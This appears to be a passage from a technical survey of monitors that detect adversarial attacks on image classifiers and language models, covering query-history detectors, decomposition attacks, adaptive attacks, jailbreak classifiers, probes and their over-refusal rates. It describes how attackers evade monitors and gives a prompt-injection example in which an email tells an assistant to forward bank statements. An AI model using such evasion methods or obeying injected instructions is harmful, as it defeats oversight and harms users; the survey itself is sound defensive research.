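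detection rate = P(distance between attack queries ≤ τ)

false-alarm rate = P(distance between ordinary queries ≤ τ)

Raising τ can only increase both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived limits on the detection rate for a given false-alarm rate and confirmed the trade-off for Blacklight and another detector on large image collections. The more widely an attacker spaced the queries, the more false alarms the detectors raised at the same detection rate.

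A longer history also makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose two unrelated images have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching. With one million stored images, about 0.1 per cent of new queries will match at least one of them. With ten million, about 1 per cent will.

Video is a particular problem because consecutive frames can be almost identical. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. After finding a group of similar queries, the detector examines how the classifier's scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which leaves a pattern over time. Lee, Fang and Chang expect no such pattern in ordinary surveillance footage.

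One detector found up to 100 per cent of the attacks in sequences that mixed attacks with harmless queries, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6 per cent. An existing detector that used only similarity had a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent. Even 6 per cent could be too high for a service with few attackers.

### Requests that are harmful only in combination

Attacks on language models can involve requests that do not look alike. Suppose someone asks an assistant for code that lists the files in a folder, then for code that encrypts a file, and then for code that displays a payment message. Each request has ordinary uses, but together the answers could form ransomware. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this a decomposition attack in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

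However accurate it is, a classifier that judges each exchange separately cannot reliably detect an attack split across several requests, because each request may be identical to a harmless user's. The monitor has to assess what the answers, taken together, would allow someone to do. Clemont and the image detectors instead look for inputs that are close to each other.

Sun and colleagues describe several recent designs. One monitor follows a conversation as it develops, and another, TurnGate, looks for the earliest reply that would complete a harmful capability. A third treats tracking the conversation and judging it as separate tasks. Other systems work across conversations. One groups similar transcripts from different accounts and passes suspicious groups on for closer examination. TwinGate retrieves earlier requests with a similar purpose and uses the decisions on them to judge the new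 one.

All of these systems depend on grouping the right requests. If a monitor splits one attacker's requests into several groups, each group may look harmless. If it combines requests from unrelated people, it may detect a harmful plan where none exists. The system could then refuse a programmer's question about how to encrypt a file because of what strangers asked.

Sun and colleagues built a test with 91 tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. The tasks required 365 smaller pieces of functionality, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They tested ten monitoring policies. When attackers could spread a task across accounts that the service could not link, none of the policies reliably stopped the attacks without blocking too many harmless requests.

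### Memory, privacy and multiple accounts

The monitors in this section store different information, which affects how much memory they need and whose requests they can compare.

| Monitor | Information stored | Memory per case | Cases compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemont | Inputs or embeddings, with outputs | About 110 kilobytes in the CIFAR-10 test, including overhead | All |
| Chen and colleagues | 256 numbers per image | 512 bytes | Those from one account |
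| Blacklight | 50 hashes per image | 1,600 bytes | All |
| Monitors of language-model requests | Text, or information derived from it | Depends on the length and design | One conversation or several accounts |

Chen and colleagues estimated that a user who sent 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes. Blacklight needs 1.6 gigabytes for one million queries, and its search time hardly grows as it stores more of them, because it looks up possible matches directly in a hash table.

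Services can also save memory by deleting old records, but attackers can then wait for the deletion before continuing. Li and colleagues calculated that if Blacklight cleared its records daily and an attacker paused after each rejection until the next day, the fastest of their attacks would take about three years. If Clemont deletes old cases, it can no longer detect conflicts between them and new answers.

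Storing users' images longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is one reason Chen and colleagues give for keeping only the encoded lists. Blacklight's hashes are designed to be hard to reverse. Clemont can also work with embeddings, but a person deciding which of two conflicting answers is wrong will usually need the original inputs. In a fairness check, the reviewer might therefore have to see two applicants' records. Conversations with an assistant can be just as sensitive, and a monitor that combines them across accounts links information that users may have wanted to keep separate.

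Clemont's fairness checks are meant to compare different people, so multiple accounts are not a problem for them. For attack detection, separate records for each account are easier to search, but an attacker can evade them by opening a new account. A record of images shared across accounts avoids this weakness because the attacker's queries still resemble each other. A shared record of language-model requests helps less, since the parts of a divided task may have nothing visible in common. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest measures outside the monitor, such as linking accounts more reliably or imposing a cost for creating new ones.

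## Detecting adversarial inputs to classifiers

Query-history detectors cannot catch an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a copy of the classifier and sends only the finished image. The monitor then has to detect the attack from that image alone. It can measure how far the network's activations for the image are from those for the training images, check whether simplifying the image changes the classifier's output, or estimate how probable the image is under a model of normal data.

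### Distance from the training classes

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that compares the activations of each new image with those of the training images. The layer before a classifier's output produces a list of activations, called features, for each image. To fit the detector, developers run the training images through the trained classifier, without changing it, and calculate the mean of each feature for each class. They also calculate one covariance matrix for all classes, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

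The score of a new image x is

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is its feature list, μ_c the mean for class c and Σ the covariance matrix. Without the minus sign, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean. The detector takes the nearest class and raises an alarm if M(x) is below a threshold.

Suppose a network has one feature for runway edges and one for threshold markings. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If an image puts both features one unit above the class mean, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 1.1. If another image puts one feature a unit above and the other a unit below, the squared distance is 10, although the Euclidean distance is the same. The second image is more suspicious because strong edges rarely occur with weak markings in the training data.

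Lee and colleagues also calculated scores for earlier layers and combined them in a weighted sum. Before scoring, they shifted each image slightly in the direction that raises its score, to separate normal from abnormal images more clearly. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of normal images, the detector caught 95.8 per cent of C&W examples, compared with 82.9 per cent for the best earlier method.

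The basic Mahalanobis score takes little computing. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured 6.1 milliseconds per image for a Mahalanobis detector and 5.9 for a check on the model's confidence. Both times include running the model's image encoder. Shifting the image takes more computing, because for each layer the detector must calculate a gradient and run the network again up to that layer.

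*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the Mahalanobis score without class information detected adversarial examples about as well as the original. The score therefore seems to measure how unusual the activations are in general, rather than how well they fit one class.

### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes a detector that needs no training. The detector simplifies each image by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing out differences between pixels. It then runs the classifier on the original and each simplified copy, and raises an alarm if the predictions differ by more than a threshold.

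If the detector keeps only eight of the 256 levels per colour, spaced about 36 apart, then 100 and 103 both become 109, and an attacker's change of three levels disappears. Suppose the classifier gives the attacked image a probability of 0.9 for "taxiway" and 0.1 for "runway", but gives the simplified copy 0.2 and 0.8. The absolute differences add up to 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. For a normal image, the two predictions should be almost the same.

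Rounding does not remove every small change. A pixel value of 127 becomes 109, but 128 becomes 146, so a change of 1 can grow to 37. An attacker who knows the rounding levels can look for pixels with values close to a boundary between two levels.

Simplifying can also remove detail that the classifier needs. Smoothing could blur a distant runway enough to change the answer without any attack.

Xu and colleagues tested combinations of these methods against eleven attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. They detected 98 per cent of adversarial digits and 85 per cent of adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. They expected the method to make adaptive attacks harder, but could not guarantee that such attacks would fail.

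Each simplified copy of the input requires another run of the classifier, so a detector with three copies needs about four times as much computation as the classifier alone.

### Models of normal images and activations

A likelihood detector learns the distribution of normal images and flags those that are improbable. Gasimov (2026), in *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor's thesis, tested one on traffic signs. A normalizing flow is a reversible network g that turns an image x into a list of numbers z. Training on clean images makes z follow a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. The likelihood of the image then follows from

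log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where p_Z is the simple distribution and J(x) is the matrix of g's derivatives at x. The second term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around the image. Developers set the threshold using other clean images, so they need no examples of attacks.

The monitor runs the flow once for each new image, which added 0.3 milliseconds to the classifier's 0.62. Against APGD, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image and chooses its own step size, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.99 across six classifiers and four sets of traffic signs. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of the full range, more than three times the common limit of 8/255. Smaller changes would probably be harder to detect.

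Gasimov also trained flows on the image together with activations from the classifier. Detection got worse when the activations came from deeper layers. Gasimov suggests that a successful attack makes the deep activations resemble those of the wrong class, so they no longer look unusual. The thesis concludes that the image alone works better, but the results are mixed. With first-layer activations, the combined version did better in 30 of 36 comparisons on two of the four sets. It was also slower, with the same classifier and its monitor taking 11 milliseconds instead of the 0.9 they took with the image alone.

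A coverage detector records which activations are normal for each class. In *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021) recorded each layer's activations on training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, then combined them into a signature for each class. At runtime, the monitor compares a new image's activations with the signature of the predicted class.

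A simple signature could hold the lowest and highest normal value of each neuron. If 300 of 10,000 neurons fall outside their ranges, the image matches 97 per cent of the signature. For ten classes, storing these ranges as 4-byte numbers would take 0.8 megabytes. The comparison does not require running the network again, and Rossolini and colleagues report little extra delay. They prefer fixed rules because a machine-learning detector may itself be unreliable.

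| Detector | Fitted beforehand | Computed for each image | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | Class means and covariance matrix | Distance from the nearest class | Small, but higher if the detector shifts the image |
| Feature squeezing | Threshold only | Difference between predictions | One classifier run per simplified copy |
| Likelihood | Model of clean images | Probability of the image | One run of that model |
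| Coverage | Signature for each class | Match with the predicted class's signature | Comparisons and memory for the signatures |

### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attack takes the detector into account, which an attack that was merely absent from the detector's training data may not do. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated ten published detectors and found that attackers could evade all of them. Researchers now treat testing against adaptive attacks as the standard for a credible claim, but not every new detector meets it.

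In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) show how much difference such a test makes. They attacked several detectors directly using PGD, which takes many small steps towards a wrong answer, and changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles.

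| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the classifier | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Mahalanobis score, simplified | 0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New verifier | 39% | 42% | 47% |

The simplified Mahalanobis score ignores correlations between features. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell to 0.0055, so attacked images almost always scored as more normal than genuine photographs. Flagging unusually normal scores would not solve the problem, because an attacker could aim for an average score instead.

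The researchers started the new verifier as a copy of the classifier, then trained it on images altered to fool the classifier and make the verifier miss the right label. At runtime, both networks process the image, which doubles the computation. The score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer. For example, if the classifier answers "taxiway" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7.

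Training against attacks accounted for most of the improvement. In one test on CIFAR-10, 54 per cent of attacks got past the verifier with this training and 99.8 per cent without it. The method also used records of normal activations to guide training, but detection was slightly better without them.

The verifier did much worse against an attack with a Euclidean limit of 3.0, catching only 2.7 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 per cent on SVHN, but 62 per cent on STL-10. The different limits may partly explain this. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of only 1.74, so the second attack could make larger changes overall. STL-10 photographs have nine times as many pixels, so the same Euclidean distance allows a smaller change to each.

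The response-profile detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far uses a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares each image and three slightly altered copies with 70 general phrases about things such as animals, vehicles and food. It then condenses the results into 43 numbers and passes them to a small trained network. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 for three attacks that ignored the detector, and 0.77 to 0.82 when the attacks took it into account. The detector took 29 milliseconds per image, or 13 without the altered copies.

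In the same tests, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74 under adaptive attack, far above the 0.0055 in *Learning to Verify*. The studies used different networks and versions of the score. Their attacks may also have differed in strength, and an attack that searches poorly can make a detector look better than it is.

Other recent detectors had very different tests:

- *FeatureLens* (2025) calculates 51 measures of an image's edges, texture and frequencies. Its main tests used FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks on the classifier, along with a ready-made collection of adversarial images.
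- *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes tests on familiar data, new data and new attack methods. None of these three settings requires an attacker who knows about the detector.
- Gasimov used fixed attacks and listed adaptive ones as a limitation.
- *USAD* (2026) compares a group of images with clean data. Its developers did test an adaptive attack, with full access to both the classifier and the detector.
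- *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, adapts a detector built for one network to another. Its final evaluation used adaptive attacks.
- Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, included adversarial examples in training but tested only ordinary errors. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.96 across three training runs, so even that result is unreliable.

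### Building a classifier from a detector

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at distance ε/2, if computing time does not matter. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

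Here, a detector is a classifier and its monitor together, so it returns either a label or a rejection. It is robust at distance ε for an image x with the right label y if

- it returns y for x itself, and
- for every image within ε of x, it returns either y or a rejection.

The first condition excludes a detector that simply rejects everything. The new classifier cannot reject images, so it has to return y for every image within ε/2 of x. Given a possibly altered image x̂, it works as follows:

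1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. It returns the label of that image, x′.
3. If there is no such image, it returns a random label.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find an input that the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

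The search may find a different image x′ first, but this makes no difference. By the triangle inequality, going from x to x′ directly cannot be farther than going through x̂:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The accepted image x′ is therefore also within ε of x, so the detector must either label it y or reject it. Since the detector accepts x′, the label must be y, and the classifier is right in every case. If the detector is robust for 80 per cent of images at ε, the classifier is robust for at least 80 per cent at ε/2.

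Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because two changes cannot turn one valid message into the other. The receiver corrects errors by choosing the nearest valid message, which works only if a single bit has changed.

The classifier is far too slow to use. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A faster gradient-based search might miss the accepted images, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

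Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject every image that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. Suppose the detector accepts an altered image x̂ that is within ε of the original x and has the wrong label. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier would have to give this image the wrong label, because the detector accepted x̂, and also the right label, because the classifier is robust around x, which is impossible.

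This second construction resembles a monitor that rejects answers without a robustness certificate. Published certificates fit the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39 per cent for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector reached 37 per cent for perturbations of up to 8/255.

### What published detectors had claimed

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For those without a direct figure, the check started from a cautious estimate:

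robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate)

A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, missed up to 19 per cent of attacks and used a classifier with an error rate of 5 per cent. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56 per cent. The table compares this claim and four others with the best results Tramèr knew of for classifiers at half the distance. The detectors in the last three rows are by Miller, Raghuram and Roth, each with colleagues.

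| Detector | Images | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 Euclidean | At least 67% | 54% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 Euclidean | At least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 Euclidean | At least 56% | 10% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | At least 66% | 79% |

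The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied the existence of a classifier far more robust than any then known. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about all attacks within the same distance. Developers who claimed only to catch particular attacks may have reported correct figures, but those figures do not show that their detectors are robust.

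Even an adaptive test can be too weak. Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector on handwritten digits and allowed changes to each image of up to 8.9 in Euclidean distance. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another, and no detector could then reliably recognise the original.

The theorem does not prove that the 12 claims are false, because unlimited computation while the classifier runs might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely. Existing methods can make a network robust on all its CIFAR-10 training images, but the robustness does not carry over fully to new images. This suggests that a lack of data, rather than of computation, limits robustness, and the construction adds no data.

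The new verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far passes the same check. On CIFAR-10, its classifier has an error rate of 7 per cent, and the verifier misses 61 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. These figures imply an accuracy of at least 27 per cent at 4/255, well below the 79 per cent of the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, so the claim is believable. But the detector may not be the best defence. In the same comparison, a classifier trained to resist attacks was right on 59 per cent of images even at 10/255, whereas the verifier missed more than half of the successful attacks at 8/255.

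The check needs error rates at a particular threshold, so it cannot test the adaptive results for the response-profile detector, which are reported only as AUROC.

### Attacks and detectors outside the theorem

Tramèr defines robustness by the worst case. A detector is not robust on an image if even one misclassified image within distance ε of it gets past the detector, even if an attacker would be unlikely to find that image. A detector can therefore fail this test and still stop attackers who don't know about it, cannot inspect the model or have little time to search. Feature squeezing's detection rates of 85 and 98 per cent are evidence about such attackers. An operator who relies on these figures has to consider how long the detector will remain secret.

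The theory also allows a detector to handle changes twice as large as a classifier can tolerate, for example up to 8/255 instead of 4/255, by rejecting some images. This is useful if the system has a safe fallback, such as handing a landing to the pilot, but less useful if it must always give an answer.

The proof also works only for distances that obey the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure sticker and printed-patch attacks by the size of one connected area, and that measure does not obey the inequality. Two patches in opposite corners of an image can each be small, but a single patch that covers both would fill almost the whole image. The theorem therefore does not show whether detecting patches is as hard as classifying images that contain them.

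The theorem applies only to detectors that decide from the current image alone. It does not cover query-history detectors, which also use earlier images, or comparisons with a satellite position, which an attacker cannot change by altering the image.

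## Detecting attacks on language models

Tramèr's theorem applies to images that an attacker may change only slightly. An attacker can send a chat assistant any text of any length, so a detector has to assess what the user is requesting or what the model writes in response.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. If the assistant followed it, the harm would fall on the user, who has done nothing wrong.

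A jailbreak detector can look for dangerous content, such as help with making weapons, but a prompt injection can be as ordinary as "forward this file" and is an attack only because it comes from someone with no authority to give that instruction. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, also counts users' attempts to override the operator's instructions as "direct" prompt injection.

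### What a detector can read

| Detector reads | When it can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before the reply begins | The harm may appear only in the reply |
| Output | While the model writes | The reply may make sense only alongside the prompt |
| Whole exchange | Before and during the reply | It has more text to process |
| Activations | Before and during the reply | It works with one model and needs access to its internals |

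None of these detectors can recognise a harmful task that someone has split across unconnected conversations, which requires the request-history monitors described earlier.

Updating the model can change a probe's error rates. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) defines a test in which the probe and its threshold stay fixed while the model changes. The probe counts as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A fall can be a bad sign because the probe may also be catching fewer attacks.

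### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses detectors to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of these detectors, in which one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply as the model wrote it. Both were language models with extra training for this task. The developers generated the training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the assistant may and may not help with. For example, it may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

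According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair of classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of queries. In a public contest, one participant found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most of the harmful questions in a given field.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past this design in further tests. In one, no single part of the prompt looked harmful. In the other, the reply looked harmless when classified without the prompt.

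Such attacks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions that Ding used, but scored 49 and 32.3 per cent under two of these attacks. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

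Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then reads the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. They used their existing input classifier for this without retraining it. The new system used about 50 per cent more compute than the old pair because it read replies with a larger model than the old output classifier.

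To reduce the cost, they built a cascade. A screening classifier about a third of the size of the main one reads every exchange and passes on about 10 per cent. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

and the screening classifier accounts for 77 per cent of it. False alarms at the screening stage waste some computing but do not cause refusals, so the researchers could set its threshold low. An attack that the screening classifier accepts, however, never reaches the main one.

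The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer main classifier and more efficient software alone reduced compute by a factor of 3, so the cascade arrangement contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

Screening used most of the remaining compute, so Cunningham and colleagues used a probe for it. At each token t, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers of the model, using learned weights. This sum is a logit, zₜ, which is positive when the estimated probability of harm is above 50%.

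The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge a reply before it is complete. If two conversations start with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent probability of harm for the shared opening, because half of its examples are labelled "harmful". The researchers made two changes to prevent this.

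They smoothed the logits by averaging them over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4, so a single odd word does not raise an alarm. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 give an average of 2.

They also weighted each position's contribution to the training error by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where the sum covers all positions s in the exchange. A position with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the error, which suits a system where a single alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

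At runtime, the probe uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number. The researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Roughly 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the probe in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. This rate was close to the main classifier's, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The recordings also cannot show how well the probe would resist someone trying to evade it.

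The probe and the main classifier made different mistakes, so the final system combines them. The probe reads every exchange and passes on about 5.5 per cent. For these, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the system would accept the exchange, although the probe alone would have flagged it.

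### The saving in computing and refusals

| System | Computing, relative to the rebuilt pair | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. According to Anthropic, it adds about 1 per cent to the total cost of Claude Opus 4 traffic.

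The researchers measured the refusal rate on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. They ran the system in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, it would refuse 500 of every million queries, compared with 3,800 for the original version, which had a rate of 0.38 per cent.

Much of that improvement came before the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair for comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of live queries. The final system refuses 0.05 per cent, slightly more than the two systems before it. That figure includes any real attacks, so false alarms make up at most 0.05 per cent of traffic.

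### What the attack counts show

Anthropic tested each system by giving outside participants eight questions about weapons and offering up to $35,000 for a strategy that got the system to answer them. Language models graded the answers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

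The last two columns of the table show how many vulnerabilities we would expect in each test at the old pair's rate, and how likely a count as low as the actual one would be by chance alone.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | Vulnerabilities found | Expected at the old rate | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 13 | |
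| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 4.2 | 21% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 10.6 | 5% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 3.7 | 12% |

For the exchange classifier, the rate fell from 0.0187 to 0.0088 per thousand queries, which Anthropic describes as a cut of more than half. But even without any improvement, 226,000 queries would yield two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in five:

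e^(−4.23) × (1 + 4.23 + 4.23²/2) = 0.21

The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the old pair, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of their having 8 or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities. The counts are not enough to rank the newer systems against each other. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce at most one vulnerability about half the time, so the final system may be no more robust than its predecessor.

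These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, but one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, which makes a low count more likely to occur by chance.

The guarded model also changed between tests, but Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. For the last two tests, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. That probably helped the attackers, in which case the newer systems did better than the counts suggest.

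Anthropic both built the systems and ran the tests. In the contest for the two-stage cascade, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail, but experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but as with the cascade, a contest can miss attacks that skilled people are able to find. The researchers also found that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through, however good the classifiers were.

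### Newer models and wider safeguards

The 0.05 per cent rate does not apply to Anthropic's newer models, whose safeguards cover more subjects. Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) can pass queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

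These refusals also affect specialists more than averages suggest. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by Vals AI, an evaluation company, in which Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond when the older model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but about 55 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin for the later Fable 5.1, and that this model's classifiers still block some harmless uses but cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

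*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier scans every conversation with the GPT-5.6 models. In the two larger models, a classifier that reads activations can pause a reply and pass it to a reasoning model, which decides whether to release it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the cybersecurity safeguards of the largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure does not show how much of the blocked activity was harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on the company's next flagship model may also interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

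### Google's probes and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed error rates for Google DeepMind's own probes, which check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores, but this fails when a prompt is very long. Suppose a harmful request of 200 tokens scores 5 per token, and the other 899,800 tokens in the prompt score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The researchers' preferred probe calculates a weighted average for every window of ten tokens and uses the highest.

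| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
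| New jailbreaks written by a language model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers combined these results into one weighted error, which was 2.64 per cent for the windowed probe and 2.04 per cent for Flash. This error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack, so it can be low even though the probe missed more than two-fifths of the new jailbreaks.

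A cascade that consulted Flash only when the probe was uncertain had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the difference in error may be due to chance. Google has deployed probes of this kind, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Guard models that anyone can download

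An operator without access to the activations can run a guard model, a separate language model that labels prompts or replies as safe or harmful. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

Researchers often compare guard models by their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were correct. This score is not enough on its own, because guards with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how often they flag harmless content. *Exstill* (2026) reports a test on 72,229 items in six languages, in which Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one point of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version on all four overall F1 scores but wrongly flagged 9.8 per cent of harmless items, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate. The company behind the test makes Polyglot-DC2-Guard, so an independent comparison might be less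 favourable to it.
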